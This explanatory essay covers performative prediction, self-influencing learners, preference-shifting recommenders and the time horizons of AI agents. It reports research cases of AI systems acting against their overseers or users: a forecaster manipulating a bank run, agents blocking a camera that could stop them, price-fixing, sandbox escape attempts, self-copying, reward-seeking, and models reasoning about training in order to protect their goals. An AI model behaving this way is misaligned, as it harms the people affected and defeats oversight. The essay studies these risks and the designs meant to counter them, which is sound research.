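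Even an honest forecaster scored by log loss expects to lose more on uncertain events. It expects to lose 0.69 nats on an event with a 50% chance but only 0.056 on one with a 99% chance. If its forecasts could change the outcome, it could lower its expected loss equally well by making the event nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to happen.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that public economic forecasts could be accurate, because people would react to them and make them wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that later scholars replied that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will match the outcome it causes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2020 and called it performative prediction.

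Being able to influence an outcome doesn't always help a forecaster predict it. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that it will be jammed, so that a forecast of p makes the real chance of a jam 0.9 − 0.8p. Only a forecast of 50% matches the real chance, and no other forecast gets a better expected score, so even with the best forecast a jam is as likely as not.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely. If the AI reports a probability of p, the real probability becomes

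f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the chance of a run that they produce. Under the logarithmic score, the AI expects to lose 0.67 nats if it reports 60%, and 0.33 if it reports either 10% or 90%. It can do better still by exaggerating to about 97%, its best report, which makes the real chance of a run about 94% and reduces its expected loss to 0.25. The best reassuring report, about 5.5%, has an expected loss of 0.30. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore make a run very likely.

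Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how the world responds to a forecast, the report with the best expected score almost never matches the forecaster's real beliefs. The error can be large even when the forecaster has little influence. Suppose each percentage point added to a forecast raises the event's real chance by a fifth of a point, and that a forecast of 87.5% would make the real chance 87.5%. Under another common rule, the quadratic score, the best report is 100%, although the event then has only a 90% chance.

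They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and scored the forecaster by the quadratic rule. The highest-scoring report was typically about as inaccurate as an accurate report with seven percentage points of probability moved from one outcome to another. For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

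Their alternative is for the newspaper to retrain its AI on what happened after each forecast, treating those outcomes as given so that the AI gets no credit for influencing them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out the conditions under which such retraining settles on a forecast that comes true. One condition is that outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecasts. Otherwise, retraining isn't guaranteed to settle on such a forecast.

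In the bank example, an AI that starts by reporting 50% would drift down to 10% as the newspaper retrains it, and one that starts at 70% would drift up to 90%. A forecast of 60% would also match the real chance, but retraining moves the AI away from it, because near 60% a one-point change in the forecast changes the real chance by more than a point. As the forecast drifts to 10% or 90%, the bank's future becomes more predictable than it was under the first forecast, although nothing in the training rewards the AI for that.

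A forecast can be accurate whether a bank stays safe or fails. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to forecast social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the forecasts affect them, but that such forecasts are often undesirable.

### Learners that change their own data

The bank's AI benefits from a single forecast. A system that makes many forecasts could also accept a worse score now to make later forecasts easier, but only if it values the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning systems do this. They call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't act on it, even though doing so would improve the learner's performance.

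In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its average squared error at the current step. If the other number has a variance of 1, this guess reduces the error at the next step by 1.

Ordinary learners kept guessing close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of performance but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own future easier now had better scores, so the process copied them. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made such learners more common.

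In another test, an agent can give up half a point now to gain one point at the next step. An agent with a discount factor γ above one-half should accept this trade. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so their agents should have refused. They did refuse without population-based training, but often accepted when trained with it in a large population.

Some agents accepted even without such selection. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept accepting 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so the delayed point from one sacrifice tended to arrive as it made the next, which made the sacrifice look smaller than it was. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee that a system will behave as if only the present mattered.

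To counter this, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any sacrifice a learner made would benefit another learner. This reduced the behavior almost to its original level in both tests, though with ten learners and replacement at every step, agents still accepted the sacrifice up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in their simulated news service. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users come back more or less often depending on how much they like what they see. The recommender tries to predict which kind of article each user will click. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, but its users' interests also changed more, and its mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Population-based training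 increased these changes only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed their users less than ordinarily trained recommenders did.

Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built these effects on users into the simulation. The experiment also shows that a system can make its surroundings more predictable without making any person more predictable. Suppose a recommender predicts half of its users with 90% accuracy and the other half with 60%. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If it drives away the second half, its accuracy rises to 90%, even though nobody's habits have changed.

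### Do recommenders make their users more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim in the book *Human Compatible*. He argues that a recommender designed to get clicks does best if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then show users items they are likely to click. Russell adds that the clicks of people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a recommender may push people toward extremes. A reader who found this surprising quoted the passage in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, and asked for evidence.

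The recommender in Russell's claim is rewarded for clicks, so predictability is a means to that reward. This makes it a closer match for instrumental convergence than a forecaster rewarded for accuracy. It also means that only some kinds of predictability are useful to the recommender, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns it no reward.

Russell helped test the idea in a simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users choose an item with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is how much they value it and β is how consistently they choose what they value. β varies with their preferences, peaking at 1 in one part of the circle and at 4 in another. Given an item worth 1 and an item worth 0, shown equally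 often, a user picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users' preferences to a part of the circle where they choose less randomly.

Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which considers only the user's next choice, with a farsighted one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement. The farsighted recommender got 31% more engagement. It shifted users' preferences away from their original ones and concentrated them in a small region. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences toward the same region, but less. The preferences of users who saw random items drifted in the opposite direction.

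They also trained both recommenders with a penalty for changing users' preferences. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Users' original preferences | Preferences that users would have developed with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Farsighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
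| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Farsighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Judged by users' original preferences, the farsighted recommender without the penalty gave them nothing of value. With the penalty, it got about 30% less engagement but satisfied those preferences better than either short-sighted recommender. A long horizon therefore did harm only when the objective ignored what happened to the users.

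Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people, and they warn that it might not do so in real settings. Nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that policies that exploit preference changes are bound to arise as platforms pursue long-term engagement, but this prediction doesn't establish how much such influence occurs.

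More recent evidence from a real platform supports one part of Russell's claim, that a feed can change people. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days. Showing people more or fewer posts hostile to the other party changed how warmly they felt toward that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers chose the direction of the change, and they did not measure how predictable the users' clicks were.

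To test the rest of the claim, a platform would have to assign users at random to its normal feed or to one that ignores engagement, then check months later whether the first group's choices had become easier to predict. It would have to use the same forecasting program for both groups. It would also have to count the people who left, because their leaving could change how predictable a group is even if no individual user had changed. The incentive Russell describes is real, but its effect on actual users will remain unknown until someone runs this experiment.

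### Language-model agents

A language model first learns to predict a fixed collection of text. This is forecasting under the logarithmic score, but the model's predictions can't change text that people have already written, so it gains nothing from making people more predictable. An incentive to do so can appear later, when developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to act.

Simulated businesses show how such agents behave over long periods. In Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers by email and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model of the same name, which its developers trained for long tasks of this kind, finished with about $4,400.

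Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models compete. In early 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. This resembles Galbraith's account of large firms, which try to control prices because they plan ahead. A cartel makes competitors' prices easier to forecast, but it also raises them, which is reason enough for a business that wants money to form one. To separate the desire for predictability from the desire for profit, Andon Labs could offer a model a choice between steady prices and higher but more variable ones with the same average profit. A model that valued predictability only for its effect on profit would have no preference unless steady prices also helped it to plan.

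The test measures how well a model carries out a long task, and gives it no reason to value anything after the last day. Suppose on day 300 the model can pay $200 for a second machine that will bring in $2 a day. The machine will have earned only $130 by the end of the year, so a model trying to maximize its final balance should refuse, even if the machine would run for another ten years. A model that bought it anyway would be either making a mistake or valuing something beyond its task. We can't tell from a high score which models would buy it.

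An agent can also try to escape restrictions without caring about the distant future. OpenAI describes a model that can keep working toward an objective over a long time and many attempts. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their software environment. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. One example came from a benchmark for training a small language model quickly. The restriction was an obstacle to the model's current task, so persistence at that task is enough to explain the behavior.

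*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked more directly for instrumental goals in models trained by reinforcement learning. One model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself. Copies might help an agent survive or get more work done, but they don't make its surroundings easier to forecast. If anything, they give the agent more actors to keep track of.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to care about how its work is graded. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it pursues what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. OpenAI compares this to an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level of a game, and learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. In other work, OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately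 about tests and training that researchers couldn't easily tell whether it thought it was in either. A reward-seeking model has reason to predict its grader, and to influence the grader if it can. But if it wants only the reward for its current task, its time horizon ends when the task does.

Some models do consider what happens after that. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report on a later model in the same series as GLM-5. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. While reading records of routine tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce this and make later misbehavior more likely. Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and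 these tests did not mention training or future models.

In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid being changed, and pursue those goals afterward. Their best guess is that the habit came from reward-seeking and reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning.

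OpenAI has published similar examples from one of its internal models. In some, the model avoided behavior that training could reinforce, and in others it considered the possible reinforcement and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training. In one group of examples, the model considered how training might favor one forecast over another. This differs from the newspaper's AI, because choosing a forecast for its effect on training influences later versions of the model, not the forecasted event.

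These reports are the best evidence here that trained systems sometimes take account of consequences beyond their current task. They are weaker evidence that the systems value those consequences. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between knowing what an action would lead to and letting that knowledge affect the choice. It suggests that in some recent incidents models had the knowledge but did not act on it. A model that writes about its successors and then does what it would have done anyway has shown only that it can reason about them. Researchers could test whether a model values its successors' goals by offering it a small gain on its current task that would set those goals back, then raising the gain until the model accepts.

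If a model acted to keep its successors' goals the same, it would make one part of the future more predictable, namely what those successors will try to do. An agent with plans for the distant future would have a strong reason to do this, since its successors might carry out those plans. But a model could also protect its goals because it has learned to treat misbehavior as something to avoid, without any plan that depends on what later models do.

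### Designs that shorten the horizon

Developers could build agents that don't value the distant future, but this would remove at most the reasons to take control whose benefits come later. The newspaper's AI makes one forecast and gets one score, so it would still score best by causing a bank run even if its γ were 0. Krueger and colleagues' experiments also show that a system can act as if it had a longer horizon than its designers gave it.

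*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. The agent works in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximize only the reward from the current one. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer and provides the rewards. The operator can leave at any time, but opening the door ends the episode.

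The barrier is needed because an agent limited only by a short episode could still use the outside world. With an internet connection, for example, it might hire someone to take over the reward system before the episode ended. In the sealed room, nothing the agent causes outside can affect its reward in time, so it has no reason to seek power in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would and has no incentive to influence the outside world.

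The proof is about an idealized agent that no real computer could run. The design also limits the agent to tasks like writing a proof or a plan for the operator to take out of the room. It can't run a factory or respond to a changing market. And because the operator is inside the room, the agent still has a reason to get that person to give it high rewards reliably, by manipulation if necessary.

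*MONA* (2025) tries to keep more of the benefits of planning ahead. Its name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an early action if it leads to rewards later. MONA removes that credit, so that training reinforces each action only for

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they are worthwhile.

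Suppose an agent could block a security camera by giving up 0.1 of reward, and doing so would let it collect an extra reward of 1 five steps later. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.95 to an ordinary agent, so it should block the camera. An agent trained with MONA should block it only if the overseer gives the action at least 0.1 of approval, and no sensible overseer would approve of it that much.

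One of the experiments uses a similar situation in a simple grid world, where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole and a camera stops the task once it sees a box go in. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera's view with one box so that it could push in more than one for extra reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one. The ordinary agent had in effect taken control of the one thing that could interrupt it, even though the task lasted at most a few dozen steps.

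The drawback is that the overseer's foresight limits the agent. If a good long-term strategy begins with a step that looks pointless, the overseer won't approve that step, and the agent will never learn from the later success that it was worthwhile. *MONA* acknowledges that an agent can still exploit a badly designed reward within a single step, but argues that this is easier to detect and fix. An overseer who liked predictable surroundings could teach the agent to control them, but the overseer would have seen and approved each step.

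Developers who use such methods must also be careful how they choose among finished systems. Suppose a company trains ten short-sighted recommenders, keeps the two whose users are most active a year later, and trains new versions from those two. The company is then selecting for effects a year away, even though no single recommender values them. This works much like the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If changing people's preferences keeps them active, the company will select the recommenders that happen to do so.

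Another approach is to restrict who may build farsighted agents at all. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define a long-term planning agent as one designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They propose that governments should bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to make them. They argue that testing can't establish that a very capable long-term planning agent is safe, because the agent could recognize the test and behave well during it. Russell, who warned about recommenders, is a co-author.

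Such a rule would ban some useful agents, such as one that manages a forest or a pension fund for decades. It would also be hard to apply to language models, because their developers don't usually write down how much the model should value each future year. A limit on task length would cover a model that spends a month writing software and has no goal beyond the finished program. A limit on the discount factor used in training would miss GLM-5.3 if it does care about later models, since that concern isn't in its written objective. Regulators would need tests of what a model gives up now for later outcomes, and the published reports on GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's internal model are only a first step toward such tests.
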